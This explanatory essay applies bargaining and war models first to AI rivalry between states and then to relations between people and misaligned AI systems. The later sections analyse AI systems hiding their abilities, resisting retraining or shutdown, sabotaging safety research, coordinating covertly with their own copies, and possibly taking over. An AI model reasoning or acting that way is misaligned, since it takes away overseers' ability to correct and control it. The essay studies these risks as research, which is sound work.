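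If the declining state fights now, it has a 60 percent chance of getting 2, so it can expect 1.2. If it waits, the most the rising state can offer today is everything, which is worth 1. In the second period the rising state only has to offer 0.1, because that is all the declining state could expect from a war by then. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.1, and the declining state fights even though its rival has offered it everything. If the rising state's chance goes up only to 0.7, waiting can be worth 1.3 and there is no war. With $p_1$ as the present chance and $p_2$ as the later one, the declining state fights when

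$$2(1-p_1)>1+(1-p_2),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p_2>2p_1$$

Both states would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 1 now and 0.2 later, if war would cause even a small loss. But the rising state can't credibly promise the 0.2, because once it is stronger, it can offer 0.1 and the declining state will have to accept.

Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war, including disputes over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Computing power is another such source, so a state that gives up advanced chips to keep the peace will face a stronger rival in the next negotiation. This is a drawback of Aarne and Petrie's suggestion that the lagging country could offer the leader a larger allowance of computing power.

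The declining state's choice depends heavily on how destructive a war would be. Suppose that a war destroys a fraction $d$ of what the two states are fighting over. In the example where the chance goes from 0.4 to 0.9, fighting now is worth $1.2(1-d)$ and waiting is worth up to $1+0.1(1-d)$. The declining state then fights only if a war would destroy less than about 9 percent. A nuclear war would destroy far more, so in this model an all-out preventive war between nuclear powers makes sense only if the declining state expects to lose something much more important to it than territory, such as its existence.

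### What AI could change between nuclear powers

Thirty years after his paper on war, Fearon asked whether AI could threaten a nuclear power in this way and concluded that it probably couldn't. His essay appears in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Before nuclear weapons, a state's chance of surviving an invasion depended on its army and economy. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but nobody can safely invade it, because it could destroy cities without first winning on the battlefield. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more may win.

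To overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, AI would have to let a state destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop almost every one it fired. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons stores at the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. Suppose there are 200 targets and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each. It would have only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 percent per target, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one survives.

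The defender can also respond by building decoys, keeping its command systems off outside networks or choosing random routes that even a very intelligent machine couldn't predict. Fearon mentions a suggestion that submarines could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where ships that hunt submarines can't follow. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities or send them by sea. Russia already seems to be developing a nuclear torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences.

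Fearon allows some exceptions. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people in charge of nuclear weapons, though he considers this fanciful. AI could also help win wars against countries without nuclear weapons, or over territory that a nuclear power considers less than vital. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Preventive war is more of a worry over Taiwan than over the survival of either great power, because AI might change the likely winner there and both sides might hope to keep the war small.

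Fearon's argument depends on the defender having time to respond. Building submarines and securing networks can take years. If an attacker's AI improved much faster than that, a deterrent that was safe in principle might be vulnerable for a while, or its owner might fear that it was. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike would still be unlikely, because no leader could be confident that it would work. He considers fear during a crisis the greater danger.

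### Promising not to use an advantage

The leading state could try to convince its rival that it would not abuse its power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States might do this if its AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but other governments may fear it. They call an attack on another country's survival "trampling".

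In a simplified version of their model, each side would lose 2 in a preventive war, and the rival would lose 8 if the United States trampled it. The rival attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 2/8, or 25 percent. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that the United States will gain the advantage and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then trample it. The combined chance is 30 percent, so the rival attacks. If American reassurances lower the 60 percent to 45, the combined chance falls to 22.5 percent and the rival does not attack. Modest reassurance can therefore prevent war when the rival also doubts that the United States will gain the advantage. If nuclear weapons raised each side's loss from a preventive war to 7, the rival would attack only if it put the chance of being trampled above 7/8, or 87.5 percent.

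It is much harder to reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain the advantage. Spending money to show good intentions doesn't work, because an aggressive state would willingly spend as much as a peaceful one. For example, if a restrained United States would pay up to 2 to avoid a preventive war, an aggressive one that expected to gain 10 from trampling its rival would pay up to 12, because avoiding the war would also let it make that gain.

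A promise would be credible if a state would lose more by breaking it than the 10 it would gain from aggression, but the damage to its reputation probably wouldn't be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the country, and other states could do little to a country that dominated them. Patell and Guest add that even a president who made the promise sincerely might change after gaining power, or be replaced by someone who doesn't want to keep it.

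The United States could instead put up collateral. Patell and Guest suggest that it keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked its rival, the host country could destroy the chips. But a trillion dollars' worth of chips, about 3 percent of annual American output today, would be worth only 0.3 percent of output if AI made the economy ten times larger. A dominant state might also seize the chips, although it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its rival, before the host could destroy them.

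The leading state could also try to make it physically impossible to trample its rival. Developers could train their models to refuse any request that violates another country's sovereignty, or engineers could build weapons that fire only after detecting an attack. The rival would then have to be sure that no unrestricted models or weapons existed in secret. The restrictions would also have to carry over to every later model that these models helped to build. Patell and Guest warn that such lasting restrictions could make AI more dangerous, since people may need to change a model's goals if it turns out to be misaligned.

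Ordinary political measures are easier but weaker. Congress could require a president to consult it before any first strike. One earlier bill of this kind covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected by the president to last, more than a week. Such a bill might not cover a strike with AI-enabled weapons, which could be over sooner and involve no soldiers.

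Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is very hard to prove in the worst case but easier to prove when the rival is unsure of American power and intentions. The second case is probably more realistic, but a preventive war is most likely in the worst case, where measures to prove restraint are least effective.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on threats instead of promises. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state that tries to dominate the others with AI. The sabotage could range from secretly disrupting a training run to destroying data centres. The name recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

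Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage rivals' attempts to build superintelligence, because a rival's superintelligence would threaten their survival whether or not the rival controlled it. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and combine it with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to remain competitive. If MAIM worked, it would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe by deterring states from rushing to build superintelligence.

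It is harder to deter a state with sabotage than with nuclear weapons. Suppose a project would bring a gain $G$ if it succeeded, sabotage would cost the state $K$, and sabotage works with probability $s$. The threat deters the state only if

$$sK>(1-s)G$$

If the project is worth \$2 trillion and sabotage would destroy \$200 billion of equipment, sabotage has to work more than 91 percent of the time to deter the project. With nuclear retaliation, the loss $K$ is so large that even a small chance of retaliation is enough. Sabotage that fails to deter a project can still delay it, but the rival has to keep sabotaging it.

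*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses the proposal, and Mazarr restates the paper's main objections in his later essay. One is that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Suppose that one project in twenty would give its owner a dangerous lead, and that a spy agency raises the alarm for 80 percent of the dangerous projects and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Only about 30 percent of its alarms would be real.

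A declared limit on the size of training runs, like the one in the draft treaty, would reduce the guesswork. But states would then have to do much of the monitoring the treaty requires, without the cooperation that makes monitoring easier.

The targets are also hard to reach. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Supporters of MAIM can reply that a secret attack on one crucial training run would need far fewer targets. But such an attack might delay the developer by only a few weeks, and it would deter nobody if the developer mistook it for an ordinary fault. Secrecy also makes sabotage more tempting because, as Karl Mueller points out in Kreps and colleagues' collection, threats of retaliation are less convincing when the victim may not know who attacked it.

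Sabotage could also escalate into war. Suppose a state would lose 10 by falling behind and 100 in a war, and sabotage has an even chance of stopping its rival. If the state is certain to fall behind otherwise, sabotage prevents an average loss of 5, so the state should attack only if the chance of starting a war is below 5 percent. If only 30 percent of alarms are real, the limit falls to 1.5 percent. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres seems very unlikely to carry so little risk, though a secret cyberattack might.

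Fear of being too late could still make both sides attack. Mazarr notes that a state that reached superintelligence unnoticed might be able to block any attack on it, so the threat of attack would fail when it was most needed. Each side would therefore want to strike early. In the bargaining example with costs of 0.1 each, suppose attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than 0.1. Then no division of the prize would keep both sides from attacking. Powell shows that both sides would still prefer some agreements to war, but neither can trust the other not to strike first.

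Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat of first strikes. Patell and Guest quote a reply to critics in which Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." Patell and Guest object that this ignores that states could build trust deliberately.

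Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more convincing as a prediction than as advice. Root's simplest game already ends in mutual sabotage, and adding AI "wonder weapons", repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Frightened governments may therefore choose sabotage, but that is a reason to reduce their fear rather than make the threat of sabotage official policy.

### Making an attack less useful

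Several strategies from RAND are meant to reduce the benefit of attacking. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States protect its AI industry well enough to survive an attack and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr similarly recommends dispersing and hardening data centres. He also recommends better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI projects.

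In the escalation example, suppose that protection lowers the chance of successful sabotage from 50 to 10 percent. Even if the danger is certain, sabotage is then worth only 1 on average, so a 1 percent chance of war is enough to make it a bad idea. Unlike the promises, protection doesn't require trust.

Better protection could also help a country compete. Jackson (2026) finds in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that when countries have to live with frequent AI accidents, a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive one.

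These strategies do less to reduce the risk that a developer loses control of its own system. Frelinger and Mueller say that theirs is not meant to restrict the pace of progress, and Mazarr's requires the United States to keep up. States that feel safer may be less desperate to win, but they may also continue work that they would have stopped under threat. A well-protected data centre is also harder for outsiders to shut down if the AI inside it is misaligned.

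### How sudden the shift would be

In the models, large, rapid shifts in power lead to war, but Mazarr doubts that AI will shift power that quickly. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Scientists would still have to test its discoveries, and factories would have to make the products.

The speed of the shift matters a lot in the model. Suppose a war now settles three periods instead of two. If the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 0.4 to 0.9 after the first period, the declining state fights unless a war would destroy more than 37.5 percent of what is at stake. If the chance rises to 0.65 in the second period and reaches 0.9 only in the third, the declining state keeps the peace as long as a war would destroy at least 9 percent. The rising state ends up equally strong in both cases, but in the gradual one it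 can make concessions to the declining state over a longer time, while the declining state is still strong enough to defend its share.

The American lead of six to seven months that ChinaTalk estimated also seems too small for a decisive shift. If a new weapon takes three years to design and deploy, China would have models as good as the ones that helped design it long before the weapon was ready. But Patell and Guest mention that a small lead could compound, because better AI helps build still better AI, and the gap could then widen quickly. Software could advance faster than factories and armies on both sides, so the first dangerous advantages would probably be in cyberattacks, which need little manufacturing.

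Governments act on their beliefs about AI, which may be wrong. Mazarr writes that most reports suggest Chinese officials see the competition as gradual, but thinks this could change if a single clear threshold appeared. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants imagined China reaching AGI first. They wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether this gave China a lasting advantage. Without such a judgement, a government might attack over a lead that would have disappeared by itself.

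In the same collection as Fearon's essay, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage, also in that collection, objects that speed makes companies and governments cut corners, and that a state could feel forced to strike first if it thought its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless. In the two-period model, a fast race also gives the rising state less time to compensate its rival. The case for openness is stronger than the case for speed, because openness would calm a government that overestimates its rival's lead. But if openness showed that the government's fear was justified, it could make war more likely, as Britain's growing certainty about Hitler did in 1939.

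## Incentives and bargaining between people and AI systems

In the models so far, people make all the decisions, and AI is something they build, sell or fight over. But if an AI system pursues goals of its own, its behaviour also depends on what it stands to gain. Economists have long studied how to get good work from someone with different aims, and how parties who distrust each other can still do business. Some researchers now apply both lines of research to AI systems.

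### Rewards as contracts

A principal-agent problem arises when someone (the principal) delegates work to an agent who has different aims and whose effort is hard to observe. Suppose a couple hire a painter and go on holiday. If they pay by the hour, the painter has a reason to work slowly. If they pay by the room, he has a reason to leave out the primer, and they won't find out until the paint peels.

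A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares it with a reward function, which assigns a value to each of an AI system's actions in each situation. The paper gives the example of a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game and rewarded for scoring points. The system learned to score by circling the same targets and never finished the race.

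Real contracts are almost always incomplete because the people who write them can't foresee everything, don't want to pay to draft every clause, and leave out anything a court couldn't verify. AI designers have similar problems, and they don't know how to turn some of their aims into a reward that a machine can learn from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think designers should expect to get rewards wrong and plan for it.

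A weaker incentive sometimes works better when only part of the work can be measured well. A school that pays teachers for test results gets more test practice and less of the teaching that tests don't measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, if a designer can easily reward a self-driving car for speed but can barely measure its courtesy to other drivers, a smaller reward for speed may produce better driving.

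Human contracts work partly because courts and social norms fill the gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because if she broke it, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would probably feel bad. A robot that earns a reward only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. A rule against breaking things wouldn't solve the problem, because breaking the vase might be the right choice if the boxes contained medicine that someone urgently needed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think an AI system must be able to work out what the people around it would consider acceptable, as the worker does.

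Language models have made part of this easier since 2018. A current model is trained on enough human writing to explain why one should walk around a vase. But the worker also has reasons to act on what she knows, such as having to pay damages, and an AI system that owns nothing can't pay them. Whether it avoids breaking the vase depends on what it learned in training.

Designers can choose what they train an AI system to do, an advantage they lack with human agents, who already have their own aims. This advantage shrinks if a capable system learns the wrong goal, because it then has a reason to stop designers from correcting it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers might have to compensate such a system for accepting correction, much as one party to a contract pays the other to accept new terms. They also suggest watching how willingly a system asks for human advice, since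 advice interferes more with a misaligned system's goals. But a clever system could ask only about decisions on which it already agrees with people.

### Why people and AI might fail to agree

Once an AI system is strong enough to resist correction, people may have to bargain with it. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war to this situation in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. In this model, both sides normally prefer some settlement to a fight. Goldstein considers only AI systems about as powerful as humanity, because a side that is far more powerful than the other has little reason to bargain.

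A settlement can fail if both sides are too optimistic. Suppose people put their chance of winning at $p_H$, the AI puts its own at $p_A$, and a war would destroy a fraction $d$ of what they are fighting over. No division satisfies both if

$$(p_H+p_A)(1-d)>1$$

If people think they have a 90 percent chance of winning a war against an AI, the AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance, and the war would destroy a fifth of what they are dividing, people will demand at least 72 percent of the total and the AI at least 40 percent. These demands add up to 112 percent, so no peaceful split can satisfy both.

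Goldstein thinks people and AI systems are especially likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. Scores on multiple-choice tests are weak evidence of who would win, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Nobody can read an AI system's plans from its inner workings, and it may behave differently in a new situation. People and AI systems may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. For example, someone who thinks an AI could never be more than an obedient tool would put humanity's chance of winning at 100 percent.

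Most of these reasons show that the outcome would be uncertain, but uncertainty alone doesn't make the two sides disagree. Developers can also test their own system far more thoroughly than a government can test a rival's army, although a system that expected a conflict might hide what it can do. In the formula, a war that destroys at least half of the total always leaves room for a deal. This result may not apply to a pandemic that killed people but left the data centres running, because it might destroy very little that the AI valued.

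Goldstein also expects commitment problems, because AI systems keep getting stronger. More data and computing power improve them, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI increasingly helps to build better AI. In the two-period model of preventive war, the declining side attacks if its rival's chance of winning will more than double. Suppose an AI has a 5 percent chance of defeating humanity now and will have a 15 percent chance later. People are then better off shutting it down now if that destroys less than about 5 percent of what is at stake. Shutting down a weak AI would destroy little, unlike a war between nuclear powers. The AI therefore has a reason to hide its abilities or to strike first.

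Some compromises would themselves shift power in every later negotiation. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI's position, and letting the AI improve itself would weaken people's.

Even if a conflict began, both sides might prefer to limit it. Human enemies often do this without talking, by stopping at a coastline or sparing cities. Goldstein models the choice as a stag hunt. With his payoffs, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, in which case the two sides would lack an obvious place to stop. He suggests capping increases in AI capability, giving AI systems their own territory, or letting them take part in democratic politics. A cap directly reduces the shift in power toward AI, but territory could increase it by giving an AI a base that people don't control.

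### Trade instead of attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a legal remedy. In their model, people and a misaligned AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack, because either would stop it from pursuing its goal. An attack by the AI would permanently disempower people. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters:

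| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The law currently treats an AI system as its owner's property. A company whose system shares 40 percent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The company keeps the benefit of the replacement, while everyone bears the risk that the old system fights back.

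Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be deleted could help in some cases. Suppose that with this right, people who exploit an obedient AI get 3,500 and leave it 1,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a fight, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if exploiting the AI yields only 3,999 in total, there isn't enough to give people more than 3,000 and the AI more than 1,000. People could also withdraw the right whenever it became inconvenient.

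Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. An AI could then agree to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. A court could enforce that agreement, but if one side broke a promise not to destroy the other, there might be no court left to enforce it. In the model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from a completed trade and 1 if they don't trade. One trade is worth far less than an attack, but an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could get by attacking.

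This calculation gives later trades the same weight as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just increase the number of trades required, but if the discount is high enough, no number of trades is enough. If each trade counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. Trade is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per trade. That allows a discount of about 20 percent a year if the two sides trade daily, but only about 3 percent if they trade weekly. The discount includes any risk that the relationship will end for another reason.

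When trade is worth more than 5,000 to each side, the rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that tries to trade with an attacker gets nothing. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to 17 percent. The model also keeps the gain from attacking fixed at 5,000, although it could grow, because trade would leave each side with more for the other to take and an AI that grew stronger would be more likely to win.

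Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. There is less conflict between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups have long traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Germany was Russia's largest trading partner when the two countries went to war in 1914. Many people expect advanced AI to be able to do all human work more cheaply than people can, and neither side had that advantage over the other in any of these cases.

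### What people would have to sell

Because of comparative advantage, a more capable party can gain from trading with a less capable one. A lawyer who earns \$1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose \$500 of income. An accountant who takes an hour and charges \$300 is therefore worth hiring. Similarly, an AI that did everything better than people might pay them for some work so that it could concentrate on what it values most.

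Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone can live on. An AI can copy itself, so it will probably run short of computer chips or energy before it runs short of time. Suppose a robot could maintain the AI's servers for a day using 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity and 10 hours of a chip's time. If an hour of chip time is worth 5 kilowatt-hours to the AI, the robot uses the equivalent of 51 kilowatt-hours, and the AI would pay a person up to that much to do the same job. If chips become so plentiful that an hour is worth only 0.1 kilowatt-hours, the AI would pay at most 2 kilowatt-hours. A person's food alone contains about 2.5 kilowatt-hours a day, and growing it takes more.

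Salib and Goldstein accept this. They write that an AI limited by energy has a strong reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. If chips are the limit, they think trade could continue for a very long time and make people immensely wealthy. But an AI short of chips also has a strong reason to build more, so the shortage that keeps people employed may not last.

People might still live on rent from land and power plants. The AI would then have to keep paying owners whose work it didn't need, even if it could take their property at little risk. Salib and Goldstein intend their proposal for moderately powerful AI systems and don't claim that rights would restrain one that could reliably overpower humanity. The proposal could still be useful if AI systems remain moderately powerful for many years.

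### Paying an early system for its help

A less ambitious proposal concerns AI systems that are misaligned but still too weak to take over. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests paying such systems to reveal their misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. A system in this position has poor alternatives to a deal, because its developer will soon replace it with a successor that may have quite different goals.

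Suppose an early AI has a 0.1 percent chance of taking over, and a later one has a 30 percent chance. With the early one's help, people could lower the later one's chance to 25 percent. They offer the early AI 1 percent of the world's future resources. It thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they would keep their word, and they can hand over the resources only if they are still in control, which has a 75 percent chance. The offer is worth $0.2\times0.75\times1=0.15$ percent of those resources, which is more than the 0.1 percent it can expect from trying to take over. People gain too, because their expected share rises from 70 to about 74 percent even if they keep their word. If the early AI had a 20 percent chance of taking over, it would refuse even an offer of everything, because that offer would be worth only 15 percent if it trusted people no more than before.

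*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that no company can promise an AI 1 percent of the world's future, and favours deals that both sides can complete soon. If AI improves very quickly, there may also be hardly any time between the first systems that developers can't control without a deal and the first that no affordable deal would satisfy. An AI with modest wants would be much easier to pay, but it might then be wrong to withhold something so cheap until the AI earns it.

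The early AI could also try to make a deal with its successor, but it can't negotiate with a system that doesn't exist yet. AI systems that run at the same time might be able to make commitments that people can't. In theory, two programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if each can read the other's code and cooperates only when the two match. Altering one program to cheat gains nothing, because its code no longer matches and the other program won't cooperate. Today's large models are much harder to read than such programs, but copies of the same model might find other ways to coordinate. This could be dangerous if they coordinated against people, so Redwood Research would also pay a system to reveal any secret signals its copies use to cooperate.

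### Promises an AI could believe

An AI has good reason to doubt such an offer. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* explains that people routinely lie to AI systems during tests, and that developers control much of what a system sees and believes. If 99 of every 100 offers are tests, the early AI in the example should value the offer at less than 0.01 percent of future resources, and would therefore refuse it.

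Lukas Finnveden has proposed that companies publish a policy stating when they intend to be honest with their AI systems. A company could, for example, reserve a phrase for genuine offers and never use it in a test. It could then still lie in tests without making its real offers less believable. But the AI has to believe that the policy is real, and a developer could also train it on false documents about the policy. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AI systems as very vulnerable to this kind of deception.

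Redwood's proposal for deals with AIs relies partly on people outside the AI company. The company would donate money to a foundation, whose trustees would spend it on the AI's behalf as long as this did no harm. The trustees can sign contracts, which the AI can't do. Developers could also build a record of keeping their word by promptly paying the AI for small favours they can check, such as pointing out a real security flaw.

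The AI's promises are hard to trust as well. People can check a security flaw immediately, but they may not know for years whether a system really stopped sabotaging their research. Redwood suggests holding most of the money in escrow until people have better tools to check. This also gives the AI a reason to want people to stay in control, since otherwise it might never receive the money.

### What there is to bargain with

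These deals assume that the AI wants something and will keep wanting it. The evidence about current models is mixed. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models resisted attempts to change their goals. In Pham and colleagues' race game, however, one sentence about an executive's taste for risk made GPT-5-nano much more reckless. The model may still have had stable preferences, because an employee might also behave differently after learning what the boss wanted.

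*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that small deals don't require the system to have consistent goals. It only has to behave better when offered a deal and care whether people keep their side of it. Researchers could test whether an offer improves behaviour by comparing cases with and without one. A long-term deal also has to bind copies of the system that took no part in the negotiation. Redwood suggests training the system on documents about the deal, but further training could change its goals. Payment would also give a system that isn't misaligned a reason to claim that it is, so developers would need a way to check.

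Paying an AI can also make it more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems the rights to improve themselves, reproduce or keep their activities private. But they suggest paying AI systems in computing power, which the systems could use for much of what those limits are meant to prevent. Suppose an AI has a 5 percent chance of defeating humanity and its earnings would raise that above 10 percent. In the two-period model, people then do better to shut it down before it earns anything, unless doing so is costly, so trade could provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent.

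People could reduce this danger by restricting how the AI may spend its money, for example by allowing only donations to an animal charity. But an AI that would be satisfied with such payments probably had little reason to seize power anyway, and one that wanted power would value them much less.
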